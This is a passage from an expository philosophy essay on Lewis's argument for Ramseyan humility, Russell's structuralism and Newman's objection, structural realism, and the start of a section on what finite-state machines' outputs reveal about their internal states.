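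The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey (1903–1930) had shown how to remove the theoretical terms. We write the whole theory as one long sentence, replace each theoretical term with a variable, and say that some properties fit the description that remains:

- **Theory:** T(t₁, …, tₙ; o₁, …, oₘ)
- **Ramsey sentence:** for some x₁, …, xₙ, T(x₁, …, xₙ; o₁, …, oₘ)

Here the *t*s are the theoretical terms and the *o*s are old terms. Lewis required the variables to stand for fundamental properties because a result by the mathematician Max Newman suggests that the sentence would otherwise have very little content. A *realization* of the theory is a set of properties that fits the description.

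The theory and its Ramsey sentence have the same logical consequences in the old language. The theory entails the Ramsey sentence, because if the named properties fit the description, then some properties do. Now suppose the theory entails a sentence S. If S contains only old words, the entailment cannot depend on which properties the theoretical terms name, so any properties that fit the description would make S true. If the Ramsey sentence is true, some properties do fit it, so the Ramsey sentence entails S as well.

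Lewis concluded that every successful prediction of the theory is equally a success for its Ramsey sentence. If the theory has several possible realizations, the Ramsey sentence is true whichever of them is actual, so we cannot find out by observation which one is.

In *Lewis's argument for Humility*, Schwarz thinks this inference needs more support. "I have a hand" and "I have something" have the same logical consequences in a language without the word "hand", but only the first leads us to expect a limb. Evidence may also support a theory that makes the evidence probable without entailing it. Schwarz offers a simpler argument. On Lewis's account of theoretical terms, "mass" means whatever plays the mass role, so the theory and its Ramsey sentence are equivalent, and no evidence could favour one over the other. But then knowing that the theory is true would not tell us which property plays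 the role, and we still need to show that no observation could tell us this.

### Attraction and repulsion exchanged

Imagine a world with four particles, a, b, c and d, and two fundamental properties, P and Q. Particles a and b have P, and particles c and d have Q. Under this world's laws of nature, particles with P attract each other, particles with Q repel each other, and a particle with P and a particle with Q have no effect on each other. So a and b move toward each other, and c and d move apart.

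We can now swap the properties, so that particles a and b have Q, and c and d have P. If we also swap the laws, so that particles with Q attract each other and particles with P repel each other, a and b still move together and c and d still move apart. The table also shows what happens if we make only one of these changes.

| Which particles have which property | P attracts and Q repels | Q attracts and P repels |
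|---|---|---|
| a and b have P; c and d have Q | a and b move together; c and d move apart | a and b move apart; c and d move together |
| a and b have Q; c and d have P | a and b move apart; c and d move together | a and b move together; c and d move apart |

An observer would notice if we swapped only the properties or only the laws, but if we swapped both, every particle would follow the same path as before.

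We can add physicists to this world, with eyes, rulers and notebooks made of the same two kinds of particle. They call whatever makes particles attract each other "pull" and whatever makes them repel each other "push". In the exchanged world, every pointer and stroke of ink is in the same place, so the physicists there write down the same theory in the same words. Particles with pull attract each other in both worlds, but "pull" refers to P in one and Q in the other, and no one could tell which from the notebooks.

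One of Hamilton's ten thousand senses would not help the physicists either. An organ could detect P only by responding to what P does, for instance if some of the organ's own particles moved towards a particle with P. In the exchanged world, an organ built the same way would respond to Q.

This is Lewis's *permutation argument*. Its conclusion is that even if we knew which fundamental properties exist, we could not know which of them plays which role. His *replacement argument* brings in properties from outside the theory. These may be *idlers*, which things in our world have but which do nothing, or *aliens*, which nothing in our world has. If an alien property R replaced P throughout the toy world and did the attracting instead, the physicists would again notice no difference. *Humility and Constraints on O-Language* (Leuenberger 2010) gives the example of a world just like ours except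 that "schmass" takes the place of mass. If we cannot rule out this world, we do not even know that mass exists, as opposed to something else that plays its role.

Lewis allowed exchanges and replacements only within a category, so a property that a thing simply has or lacks cannot take the place of a relation or of a quantity that comes in degrees. Leuenberger points out that spatial and temporal distance might be the only members of their category. If so, the replacement argument would not apply to them. We may then know the orange's shape, if its roundness consists in the distances between its parts, even though we do not know what fundamental properties those parts have.

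### What the argument assumes

Lewis's conclusion depends on several assumptions, and his critics have disputed most of them:

- The laws of nature are contingent, so the property that attracts in our world could have repelled.
- A property is distinct from its role. Philosophers call this *quidditism*, from the Latin for "what".
- Neither our words nor our experiences single out a fundamental property except through its role.
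- To know which property occupies a role, we need to know more than that exactly one property does.
- Physics has a lowest level.

If the laws were necessary, only one column of the table would describe real possibilities. If the physicists knew which column it was, they could work out from the movements which particles had P. Lewis rejected necessary laws because he held that any combination of distinct things is possible. The same principle allows attraction to go with Q instead of P.

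If a property were only its role, the world with both exchanges would just be the original world with the letters "P" and "Q" swapped. According to quidditism, it is a different world.

Whittle (2006), in *On an Argument for Humility*, explains why the lowest level of properties matters. If every property consisted of simpler ones, we could always learn more about the occupant of a role by finding its parts. Geneticists once knew genes only as whatever passed on certain traits, and later learned what genes are made of. Without a lowest level, we would never finish this work, but no particular property would be unknowable in the way Lewis described.

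Alyssa Ney thought that arguments like Lewis's contradict themselves by relying on physics to show that all fundamental properties are relational and then on metaphysics to add some that are not. Robichaud and Langton reply that the premise concerns only the fundamental properties we can learn about from science. Lewis did not assume that physicists had discovered that every fundamental property is relational. Simon Blackburn made a similar point about how physics works, rather than about one of its results, when he wrote that future science could give us "only a better pattern of dispositions and powers".

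### Whether this is only ordinary scepticism

Jonathan Schaffer thinks that Lewis's argument is a small-scale version of scepticism about the external world. Lewis says we cannot know that P attracts, because our experience would be the same if Q did. Similarly, the sceptic says we cannot know that there are tables, because our experience would be the same if a demon were deceiving us. Schaffer thinks that whatever answer we give to the sceptic should also work against Lewis.

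Robichaud and Langton reply that nobody can live as though there were no tables, whereas a person can accept humility and carry on as before. This is true, but the difference is between the conclusions, and Schaffer is comparing the reasoning. To show that the cases differ, we need an answer to the sceptic that does not also work against Lewis.

The appeal to the best explanation is such an answer. We may prefer tables to the demon because tables explain our experience more simply. But the toy world and its exchanged counterpart are equally simple, since each has two properties, two laws and the same arrangement of particles. Yates (2018), in *Three Arguments For Humility*, notes that worlds with the same structure are equally complex. So we cannot use simplicity to choose between P and Q.

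Langton answered the sceptic without appealing to simplicity, by using Lewis's own account of knowledge. Lewis held that we know something if our evidence rules out every possibility in which it is false, apart from those we may properly ignore. In ordinary conversation we may ignore the demon, so we know that there are tables. Langton argued that by the same standard we should be able to ignore the exchanged worlds and know things in themselves, though we would lose this knowledge as soon as somebody raised the possibility of an exchange.

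It is hard to say what this knowledge would consist in. A person who ignores the demon already understands the sentence "There is a table", and now counts as knowing that it is true. A physicist in the toy world who ignores the exchange can only say that pull attracts, which she could say without ignoring it. Kelly (2013), in *Ramseyan Humility, scepticism and grasp*, considers whether Lewis's argument is just a form of traditional scepticism. According to Yates's summary, Kelly attributes to Lewis a different argument, about what we can grasp. To grasp that water plays a certain role, we must be able to tell whether it plays that role in any world described to us, without referring back to our own. Somebody who knows that water is H₂O can do this, but the physicist can't do it for pull, because she knows pull only as whatever attracts in her world. If this requirement is fair, she does not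 understand the proposition she would have to know, and ignoring a possibility will not help her understand it.

### What it takes to identify a property

Whittle accepts Lewis's account of properties for the sake of argument but thinks Lewis exaggerates our ignorance. In the tradition of Russell, P. F. Strawson and Gareth Evans, to identify a thing is to be able to distinguish it from everything else. A description that fits only one thing is enough. Lewis assumed that the final theory has exactly one realization in our world, so "the property that makes particles attract each other" picks out exactly one property in the toy world. The physicists can therefore identify that property.

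Lewis thought that to identify a property, we must also be able to distinguish it from every other property that could have played the same role. Whittle tests this requirement on a historian who knows everything there is to know about Napoleon. Some philosophers believe there is a possible world where Napoleon and Nelson have each other's characteristics. If they are right, everything the historian knows about Napoleon could have been true of somebody else. By Lewis's standard, she would then not know who Napoleon was, which is hard to believe.

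In *A partial defense of Ramseyan humility*, Dustin Locke (2009) replies that Lewis's demanding sense of "identify" is legitimate, even if it is not the only one. Yates reports that Locke also thinks Whittle makes this knowledge too easy to get. If we learn only that exactly one person invented the zip, we can describe that person as "the inventor of the zip", but we have not learned who it was.

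The comparison with the zip is not quite fair, because we know one fact about its inventor, whereas the final theory would give us every fact about what a property does and where things have it. If we knew as much about the inventor of the zip as Whittle's historian knows about Napoleon, most people would say that we knew who it was. But Whittle and Dustin Locke disagree less than they seem to. She admits that we do not know what the property is like apart from its role, and Langton's Kant denied only that we could know this. They disagree about whether this ignorance should count as not knowing *which* property it is.

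### What our words and thoughts can reach

On Leuenberger's reconstruction, Lewis needs the premise that the old language can express only truths about structure. Two worlds have the same structure if we can pair the individuals and fundamental properties of one with those of the other so that the same patterns hold. The toy world and the exchanged world have the same structure because we can pair them by matching P to Q. The premise then implies that every sentence of the old language is true in both worlds or false in both.

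Leuenberger thinks that Lewis neither stated nor defended this premise and that it is very implausible. Lewis allowed the old language to include metaphysical vocabulary and words like "here" and "now", so it is not limited to reporting observations. Robichaud describes an awkward consequence of the premise. Suppose two worlds have the same structure, but physical properties play the roles in one and ghostly, non-physical properties play them in the other. The statement that everything is physical is true in only one of these worlds, so if the premise were true, we could not even entertain that statement. Yet philosophers have debated it for centuries, and Lewis himself believed it.

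A defender can admit that some old words express more than structure. The word "physical" might distinguish P and Q together from all ghostly properties without distinguishing P from Q. But this admission weakens the defender's position, because the defender must now argue that no other word distinguishes P from Q. Schwarz suggests that "water" might distinguish mass from schmass. If water must contain hydrogen, hydrogen must contain protons, and protons must have mass, then a world with schmass instead of mass has no water, and anyone who knows that there is water can rule that world out. Schwarz doubts that this works, because we may know water, too, only as whatever plays a certain role.

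#### An argument that does not depend on language

Yates tries to avoid the problem by arguing from Lewis's account of the mind. For Lewis, a person is in pain if some state in her has the typical causes and effects of pain. In humans, that state may be the firing of certain nerve fibres. In a Martian, it may be the inflation of cavities in the feet, and the Martian would still feel pain. Lewis treated belief in a similar way. So what people feel and believe depends on which causal roles are filled, whatever states fill them.

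Suppose that a physicist in the toy world knows that P attracts. The exchanged world has a physicist who matches her in structure and could use the same method. Neither has an advantage, so the second physicist would know that Q attracts, and their beliefs would differ. But everything in one world has the same role as its counterpart in the other, so on Lewis's view of the mind their beliefs must be the same. This is a contradiction, so neither physicist has the knowledge.

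The argument is valid, but many philosophers would reject its account of the mind. Hilary Putnam held that what we think about water depends partly on what water is made of, even if we have never heard of H₂O. If pull works in the same way, the physicist in the toy world has thoughts about P, and her counterpart has thoughts about Q. But both would express their thoughts in the same words, and neither could tell from her thoughts which world she was in. On Putnam's view, the physicist may have knowledge about P, but she still could not tell that it was P rather than Q.

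Experience might tell us more than thought can about what fundamental properties are, if those properties are themselves felt qualities. Lewis recognised this exception, according to Majeed (2016). It requires that every fundamental property in our world is a felt quality and that simply having such a quality reveals what it is. Lewis did not accept that experience reveals so much.

### Properties that are nothing but powers

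A dispositionalist rejects quidditism, holding that a fundamental property is a power with nothing further behind it. The physicist Michael Faraday took this view of matter in 1844. He distinguished a particle's nucleus from its forces and pointed out that we only ever encounter the forces. He held that "the substance consists of the powers" and that there is no reason to assume a nucleus we know nothing about. John Hawthorne has similarly asked, "Why invoke what you don't need?", arguing that science gives us no idea of negative charge beyond whatever plays the charge role.

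On this view, P just is the power to attract, so it makes no sense to suppose that P repels. The second column of the table describes an impossible situation, and the physicists know everything about P once they know what it does. This is the simplest way to avoid Lewis's conclusion. But the simplicity counts in its favour only if we need nothing besides powers, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three reasons to think we need something more.

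A power seems to be a way one thing relates to others. If particle a is only what attracts b, and b is only what a attracts, there seems to be nothing for the relation to hold between. Some dispositionalists answer that a thing has its powers by itself, even when nothing else exists. Others accept that relations might exist without any further things that they relate.

A list of powers also seems too abstract to describe a physical thing. David Armstrong asked what distinguishes a body from an empty region of the same size and shape. If we say that the body keeps other bodies out, we have said only what it does to them, and we can ask the same question about those bodies. Some philosophers and physicists reply that the world may be a mathematical structure with nothing to fill it in.

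Finally, a thing can have a power that it never uses. Suppose that a and b remain too far apart to affect each other. It is still true that they would attract each other if they came close, and we may ask what about them now makes this true. Mill's possibilities of sensation raised the same worry. This is the most persuasive of the three reasons, but a dispositionalist can say that the power is itself a present feature of the particle and needs no further property to ground it. Lewis's P also would not explain the attraction without the law, because in other worlds P makes particles repel each other.

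#### A property tied to its role

A position between Lewis's and the dispositionalists' holds that P is more than its power to attract but could not exist without it. The exchange would then be impossible, but Robichaud and Langton argue that we might still be ignorant of what P is in itself. Suppose that a woman could not have had different parents. If we learn who her parents were, we learn something essential to her, but we do not yet know who she is. Schaffer adds that the argument needs only possibilities that we cannot rule out, whether or not they are really possible. Before anyone knew water's composition, nobody could have ruled out that it was something other than H₂O, though many philosophers think that it could not have been anything else. So a dispositionalist who wants to avoid humility has to say that P is nothing more than the power.

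#### The word that broke the glass

Whittle thinks that quidditism has a more serious problem than ignorance. She imagines a soprano who shatters a glass by singing the word "shatter" at a high pitch. The glass would have broken whatever word she sang, so the word's meaning played no part in breaking it. Similarly, if Q could have done everything that P does, what P is like seems to make no difference to what happens. That would be odd for a property that physicists are supposed to need for their most basic explanations.

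She also considers a reply that compares only worlds with our laws, which means staying within one column of the table. Under the original laws, a and b would have moved apart if they had had Q instead of P, so it does matter that they have P. The soprano's case is different because, under the actual laws of sound, another word at the same pitch would still have broken the glass. The reply seems right, provided that the laws are about P itself and not merely about whatever attracts.

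Robichaud prefers the view that some properties are distinct from powers, but he does not claim to have refuted the view that there are only powers. He thinks there is a fact about which view is true but nobody can discover it, and that the choice between systems of metaphysics eventually becomes a matter of taste. This weakens the case for saying that we are ignorant of intrinsic properties, because if there are only powers, there are no such properties to be ignorant of.

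### Whether the missing knowledge matters

Lewis was not troubled by his conclusion. "Who ever promised me that I was capable in principle of knowing everything?" he wrote. Whittle thinks Lewis's account of properties explains his calm. On that account, fundamental properties have no parts, and their powers do not belong to their natures, so it is difficult to see how P and Q could differ except in being two distinct properties. Armstrong said he needed only the bare identity and difference of such properties. If that is all there is to them, the physicists in the toy world lack very little. They know that one property attracts and another repels. They do not know which is P and which is Q, but "P" and "Q" are only labels we attached.

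In this form, humility faces the same difficulty as Hamilton's bare substance. We found that if the substrata of two oranges differ only in being two separate things, there is no further difference between them that we could fail to know. Lewis can at least say that we don't know which of two possible worlds is ours. But when we try to say how the worlds differ, we can only repeat that P is in one place and Q in the other.

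Robichaud and Langton object that Whittle claims to know too much, because if we do not know what the fundamental properties are, we do not know that they are featureless. They may have rich natures, and Kant thought we could not even rule out that what lies behind matter is a thinking thing. In the rest of his thesis, Robichaud argues that we cannot tell whether the fundamental properties are physical or mental. He concedes that without an addition like this, Lewis's conclusion would be about as interesting as not knowing how many fruit flies existed a thousand years ago.

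But if P and Q have rich natures, it is harder to show that we could never detect the difference between them. Suppose that P is a faint feeling and Q is nothing like a feeling. If our own experiences are partly composed of properties like these, then exchanging P and Q might change what we feel. The physicists would no longer have the same evidence in both worlds, and Lewis's argument would fail at that step. We can be confident that the exchange would go unnoticed only if P and Q contribute nothing of their own to anyone's experience. There could still be an important difference that we could never detect, if the particles had feelings that we did not share. Robichaud and Langton insist that humility does not rule this out, but they consider it extravagant to believe it.

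## Whether we can know the structure of what we do not observe

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis argued that because we do not know the fundamental properties, we also lack perfect knowledge of nearly every property that consists of them. But he did not deny that we, like the physicists in the toy world, know the patterns in which things attract and repel each other. Some eighty years earlier, Bertrand Russell (1872–1970) had proposed that science can discover only such patterns in the unobserved world.

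Russell set out this proposal, a compromise between Hamilton's view and Locke's, in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). He accepted that the effects things have on us do not reveal what those things are like. But he thought it "only very partially true" that the unperceived cause of a perception must be a thing in itself or a Spencerian Unknowable, because effects reveal how their causes are related to one another.

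### From differences in effects to differences in causes

Russell used *percept* for what a person experiences in perceiving, such as a noise or a patch of colour, and *stimulus* for the event just outside the sense organ that causes the percept. He assumed that different percepts have different stimuli, so if a person hears two notes at once, two physically different stimuli have reached her ear. We can arrange the notes we hear from low to high, and Russell inferred that their stimuli also form a series, ordered by some character that corresponds to pitch. We cannot learn from this inference what that character is. He said that when we reason about the stimulus of a colour, we may use blue's difference from red or yellow, but not "the blueness of blue".

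Russell supported this with the example of a dictaphone. A listener hears a conversation while the machine records it, and later hears the recording. The two experiences have the same pattern, so whatever happened in between, in the air and on the record, must have preserved it. The machine would have worked anywhere near the speakers. Russell concluded that events with the same pattern fill the region around the speakers, whether or not anyone is there to hear.

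This is a partial answer to Mansel, who said that we have no means of comparing an object with our perception of it. Russell's listener compares only two percepts, one at each end of a chain of events, and infers something about the events between them. But the listener can infer only their pattern, since the grooves on the record are otherwise nothing like a voice.

Even the pattern may be incomplete, because stimuli can differ without producing different percepts. We cannot see a man frown from half a mile away, and two glasses of water may look exactly alike although only one of them causes typhoid. Different percepts do need different stimuli, but the causes may have more structure than their effects. Russell thought this was why we can never rule out that some other theory would fit the known facts equally well.

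With that qualification, Russell held that wherever we reason from perceptions, "it is only structure that we can validly infer". He recommended "complete agnosticism" about the rest of the physical world. The mathematician Max Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, compared the knowledge Russell allowed us to what a blind man could learn about a picture from other people's descriptions.

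### Sameness of structure

Frigg and Votsis (2011) define a structure as a set of objects together with relations on it. Suppose that a set A has a relation R, and a set B has a relation S. The two have the same structure if we can pair each member of A with exactly one member of B, leaving nobody out, so that:

- for any x and y in A, R holds between x and y if and only if S holds between their partners in B.

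Newman gave the example of four people, each of whom knows exactly two of the others. The first knows the second, the second knows the third, the third knows the fourth, and the fourth knows the first. If we draw four dots on a circle and join each dot to its neighbours, the drawing has the same structure as the group, though a line on paper is nothing like an acquaintance. If instead one person knew the other three, who did not know each other, we could not match the people to the dots, because no dot has three lines. A set of dots with no lines or other specified relation has no structure.

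Newman admired this part of Russell's theory because it gave a clear meaning to questions about things nobody can perceive. His example was the claim that matter consists of atoms, which he explained by comparing matter to the London Underground. The best way to describe the whole network is to draw a plan of each station, with its halls and passages, and then a map on which each station is a single dot. Matter consists of atoms if its parts fall into groups, as the halls and passages fall into stations. We can ask whether they do without knowing anything else about what an atom is like, and Newman thought the evidence suggested that they do.

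### Newman's objection

Newman objects to the claim that we know only the structure of the unobserved world. If that were all we knew, we could not say which relation produces the structure, only that some relation or other has a certain pattern.

Suppose that three strings, a, b and c, sound behind a screen that nobody can ever look behind. We hear a low note, a middle one and a high one, and infer that the strings stand in a corresponding order. We may not say that they are in order of tension or length, because that would go beyond structure. Our claim is therefore:

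- For some relation R, R puts the three strings in order.

A relation R puts strings in order if it meets two conditions. For any two strings, it must place exactly one before the other. And if it places one string before a second, and the second before a third, it must also place the first before the third. Russell's definition lets us identify a relation with the set of pairs for which it holds. The table lists every relation that puts three things in order.

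| Order | Pairs in which the first member comes before the second |
|---|---|
| a, b, c | (a, b), (a, c), (b, c) |
| a, c, b | (a, c), (a, b), (c, b) |
| b, a, c | (b, a), (b, c), (a, c) |
| b, c, a | (b, c), (b, a), (c, a) |
| c, a, b | (c, a), (c, b), (a, b) |
| c, b, a | (c, b), (c, a), (b, a) |

All six relations exist as soon as the three strings do. If the strings differ in tension, one of the six is the order from slackest to tightest. But all six sets of pairs would still exist if the strings were exactly alike. The claim is equally true of three oranges or three kings, so we learn from it only that there are three things behind the screen.

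The same reasoning works for any structure. We draw a map with as many dots as there are things, pair each thing with its own dot in any way we like, and let R hold between two things whenever a line joins their dots. R now has the structure of the map, because we defined it that way. Three things have nine ordered pairs, counting those that pair a thing with itself, so there are 2⁹, or 512, two-place relations among them, including every pattern the three things could form. As *Is Structure Not Enough?* explains, the existence of the relations follows by logic from the number of things, so only the number is left to discover by observation.

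Russell had come close to seeing this. He remarked that the only collections we know for certain to have the mathematical properties of the physical world "are built up out of numbers". He did not take matter to be an arrangement of numbers because matter is connected with perception. But if we describe that connection by its pattern alone, some relation among the numbers has that pattern too.

#### Genuine relations and lists

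An obvious reply is that a set of pairs is not a real relation. Newman called a relation *fictitious* if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between. He imagined four events named a, α, β and γ, and a relation that holds only between a and each of the other three. This relation is fictitious if we specify it by listing the pairs. But the relation of having names from different alphabets holds between the same pairs, and it is not fictitious. If we know one structure of the events, we can name each event after its point on the map, and then construct relations of this kind to fit any structure we like.

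Someone who wants to exclude these relations too must call them trivial and say that the world's structure comes from an important relation. Newman could see no way to judge importance when all we know about the relations is which things they hold between. Importance would have to be a basic, unanalysable feature of the world, which he thought absurd. Even if it were, he added, we would still need evidence that important relations do not produce every possible structure, and among familiar things they often seem to produce them all. The strings might differ in tension, length, thickness, weight, age and distance from the door, and these differences could easily supply all six orders.

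### Russell's reply

In a letter to Newman of 24 April 1928, quoted in Landini's *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (2018), Russell agreed that his statements about knowing only structure were "either false or trivial" and said that he was "somewhat ashamed" of not having noticed. He said he had never really meant them. He had always assumed that perceived and unperceived events are continuous in space and time, and in particular that they could share a region of space-time, a relation he called *co-punctuality*. He thought that we can perceive this relation among our own percepts, so if it also holds among unperceived events, we know more about them than their structure. He admitted that he had not yet worked out how far this would answer Newman's objection.

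Landini thinks Russell conceded less than he seems to. Russell remarked in passing that a claim about the number of events is not quite so trivial if the number is finite. Landini believes he meant "not finite", because he takes Russell to have been thinking of well-orderings, in which every group of members has a first. A finite collection can be well-ordered in only one pattern, so its number of members fixes the pattern. An infinite collection can have many patterns. For example, the whole numbers can run 0, 1, 2 and so on, or start from 1 with 0 placed after all the others. Since Russell assumed infinitely many events, Landini concludes that Russell had already avoided the objection as he understood it.

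If Russell did understand it this way, he missed its point. The whole numbers have both arrangements at once, so it is true both that some relation arranges them in the first way and that some relation arranges them in the second. An infinite number of events does not make either claim more informative. Landini also acknowledges that Russell's typed letter, which he corrected by hand, shows no sign of a missing "not".

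Landini has a better point about causes. Russell assumed that we know each percept to have a cause, and that different percepts have different causes. This is knowledge neither of structure nor of what the causes are like, but it lets us say that string a causes a lower note than string b. That would be false with the letters exchanged, so it is more than a claim about how many strings there are. But it concerns what the strings do to us, and Hamilton would have accepted it as relative knowledge. Co-punctuality would give us more, because it could hold between unperceived events.

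### The objection to Ramsey sentences

Philosophers returned to Newman's objection when they expressed the structure of a scientific theory by its Ramsey sentence, which replaces the theoretical terms with variables. In *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter* (1985), Demopoulos and Friedman argued that if a theory is consistent and all its observable consequences are true, its Ramsey sentence must also be true, provided that the world contains the right number of things. They concluded that "only cardinality questions are open to discovery", meaning questions about how many things there are. Russell's belief in an external world would then hardly differ from the view that we know only what we perceive.

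Ketland worked out the details in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification* (2004). On his account, a *model* of a theory is a collection of objects with relations that make the theory true. The Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model that matches the observable world and contains the right number of unobservable things. Such a model is enough because we can pair its unobservable objects with the unobserved things in our world and carry the relations across, as we did with the dots and the strings. So a chemist who accepts only the Ramsey sentence of atomic theory commits herself to what the theory implies about gauges and test tubes, and to the existence of enough unobserved things to stand in for the atoms.

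A theory's Ramsey sentence is true only if the theory has a model that matches the observable world in full. *Does the Truth of a Ramsey Sentence Reduce to its Observational Consequences?* (2013) points out that Demopoulos and Friedman's wording is not quite right, because a theory's observational consequences can all be true while its Ramsey sentence is false. For example, there could be an endless row of days, each of which we could reach by counting from the first. According to a theory, the first day has a hidden property, every day that follows a day with the property also has it, and yet some day lacks it. No property fits this description, so the Ramsey sentence is false. But if we may talk only about which day is first and which follows which, in ordinary first-order logic, we cannot deduce anything false about the days from the theory, because we cannot express that counting reaches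 all of them. The theory has a model, but it includes extra days that nobody could count to.

The exact result also depends on how we separate the observable from the theoretical, though Ketland, in *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013), thinks every version leads to more or less the same outcome. This correction therefore does not help Russell much. He never wanted to defend a theory that fails because no arrangement of properties could fit the observable facts.

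### What would make a claim about structure informative

We can give the claim about the strings more content by saying that a *natural* relation orders them. A natural relation marks a real likeness or difference among things, as tension does and a list of pairs does not. Lewis made a similar restriction when he required the variables in his Ramsey sentence to stand for fundamental properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007), Melia and Saatsi propose to save structural claims with notions such as naturalness and causal significance.

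This requires knowledge that is not structural. We would have to understand what makes a relation natural and have some reason to think that one orders the strings, though we would not have to know which one. The difference in pitch gives us such a reason, because a difference in tension would explain it and a mere list of pairs would not. The restriction to natural relations also rules out more in large collections than in small ones. We can easily find natural relations that put three strings in any order we like, but it is much harder to find one that happens to fit an intricate pattern among millions of particles. Newman's expectation that important relations would produce every structure therefore seems too pessimistic.

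Demopoulos objects that theories can make significant claims about relations that are not natural. Sharing a postcode is not a natural relation, for example, but we can discover that people who share one also share a water supply. If the variables in a Ramsey sentence stand only for natural relations, the sentence cannot express such a discovery unless we can first restate the discovery in other terms.

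Another way to add content is to keep some relations that we already understand. Newman recommended this to Russell, and some recent defenders of Ramsey sentences do something similar. They point out that words such as "extended" apply to both observable and unobservable things, so we need not replace them with variables. If we keep the word "longer", we can claim that the longer strings give the lower notes. Not every trio of things satisfies this claim, and we could be wrong about it. But this returns us to something like Locke's view that the parts of a grain of wheat still have a size and shape when they are too small to perceive.

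Demopoulos replied that a Ramsey sentence of this kind still claims nothing beyond the theory's observational content and the number of things. The disagreement seems to depend on what we count as observational. If the lengths of the unseen strings count, he is right that the remaining variables add nothing to them. But anyone who knows those lengths already knows something about unobserved things, so a realist who knows them does not need the variables to add much.

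Newman admitted that his own recommendation raised difficulties. We first learn of nearness in space and time from our percepts, and we would have to extend the notion to the insides of atoms, where it might not have a clear meaning. Russell would also no longer be able to claim that his theory avoided the problems of the Spencerian Unknowable. And Newman asked why, if we know one relation directly, we should not know other things that are not structural. *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) argues that a general form of his objection threatens every theory on which we perceive things through their effects. A defender of such a theory needs to explain how we come to understand any relation among the causes. Russell's answer, that we perceive the relation among percepts and then apply it elsewhere, is reasonable for number and order,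 which we easily apply to unseen things. It is less certain for space, since Russell insisted that physical space might share only its mathematical properties with the space we see.

We could instead add claims about what would happen in other conditions, such as that if string a had been beyond b in the relation R, its note would have been higher than b's. A set of pairs cannot support this claim, because it records only how the strings are actually arranged. James Ladyman and Don Ross use this point to argue that the objection does not affect their view. They think that science describes *modal structure*, the pattern of what can, must and would happen, and they deny that a relation is merely a set of pairs.

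Whether such a claim is about the strings depends on the change we have in mind. If we could make and observe the change, for instance by turning a peg on our side of the screen, we have connected pegs with notes, and Mill could accept this as a fact about possible sensations. If the change is in the strings themselves, we have to understand what it would be for a string to change with respect to R, and we cannot learn this from the pattern. We can explain it with the notions of cause and law, but only if we understand those notions independently of the pattern.

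### Worrall's structural realism

In 1989 the philosopher John Worrall revived the idea that we can know the structure of what we do not observe, to settle a dispute about the success of science. Scientific realists hold that our best theories are roughly true even about unobservable things. Their main argument, in Hilary Putnam's words, is that realism is the only philosophy that "doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Their opponents reply that past theories also made successful predictions, yet referred to things we now think do not exist. Larry Laudan argued in 1981 that we have no reason to expect better of current theories.

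Worrall's example was light. Augustin Fresnel explained it in the early nineteenth century as a vibration in an elastic solid ether that filled all space. James Clerk Maxwell later explained it by an electromagnetic field, and physicists no longer believe in the ether. But Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects survived the change. Worrall concluded that "the continuity is one of form or structure, not of content", and that we should believe our theories about structure but not about the nature of things.

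The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds continuity of this kind even in the theory of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought was released in burning. They classed burning, breathing and the conversion of metals into powdery ash as one kind of process, and the smelting of ore as its reverse. Antoine Lavoisier kept this classification when he replaced phlogiston with oxygen.

Newman's objection is most damaging to Worrall's position if we identify a theory's structure with its Ramsey sentence. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey-Sentence Structuralism, II* (2013) compares this version of the position with the constructive empiricism of Bas van Fraassen, who holds that to accept a theory, we need only believe that it is correct about observable things. Ketland's result implies that a structural realist of this kind believes the same and adds only that there are enough unobservable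 things. This version therefore differs very little from van Fraassen's view, although Worrall thought his position was a middle one between realism and its opponents.

Worrall and Elie Zahar accepted in 2001 that the Ramsey sentence expresses only a theory's empirical content, but argued that this content is rich enough for a form of realism. Worrall defended the position against Newman's objection again in 2007. Their claim is hard to assess until we know what they count as empirical content. If it includes the sizes and causes of unobserved things, their position is realist, but it implies that we know more than structure. They have given up realism if the content is limited to what we could observe.

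Structural realists can be less strict than Russell and hold that we know the properties and relations of unobserved things but not the individual things that have them. Newman's objection does not apply to this view. Henri Poincaré, whom Worrall regarded as a forerunner, thought we can know the true relations between "real objects which Nature will hide forever from our eyes". Ladyman goes further and prefers to treat structural realism as a theory of what exists, not as a limit on what we can know. This version, *ontic structural realism*, gives structure priority over the individual objects in it, and some of its defenders think there are no hidden natures for us to be ignorant of.

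The 2023 revision of the encyclopedia entry still describes structural realism as the form of realism that many on both sides consider the most defensible, though its supporters disagree about what structure is. As an example of what survives a change of theory, the entry gives Newton's explanation of why the same side of the Moon always faces the Earth. Newton attributed this to the tidal effect of the Earth's gravity, and physicists kept his explanation when general relativity replaced his theory. The explanation is a good case for realism because it covers how the Moon would behave in other circumstances as well as how it is arranged now. But it depends on our knowing that one thing affects another, so someone who relies on it can no longer say that structure is all we know.

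## What a machine's outputs reveal about its internal states

Structural realism is hard to test because nobody can look behind the phenomena to check whether we have the structure right. But if a machine sits in a closed box, we can compare what its designer knows is inside with what someone else could work out from the buttons and the display. In the 1950s and 1960s, mathematicians and engineers found out exactly how much an outsider could work out about two simple kinds of machine. One kind has a limited number of separate states, like a light switch. The other has quantities that vary continuously, like the water level in a tank.

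### Two boxes with the same display

A *finite-state machine* has a finite number of states and accepts a finite number of different inputs. Its present state and the input determine its next state. We will mostly consider machines whose output depends only on their present state. In Mealy machines, the output also depends on the input, but this makes little difference to the results.

Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, use the example of a turnstile, which is either locked or unlocked and has two inputs, a coin and a push on the bar. The turnstile gives no visible response to a coin. But someone who pushes before inserting a coin finds the bar locked, and someone who pushes afterwards can walk through. The coin must therefore have changed something inside.

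Two states are *equivalent* if every finite sequence of inputs would produce the same sequence of outputs from both. The turnstile's two states are not equivalent, because a push gives a different result in each. Two machines are equivalent, or *observationally equivalent*, if their starting states are equivalent. A person who could only supply inputs and read outputs would never find a difference between two such machines.

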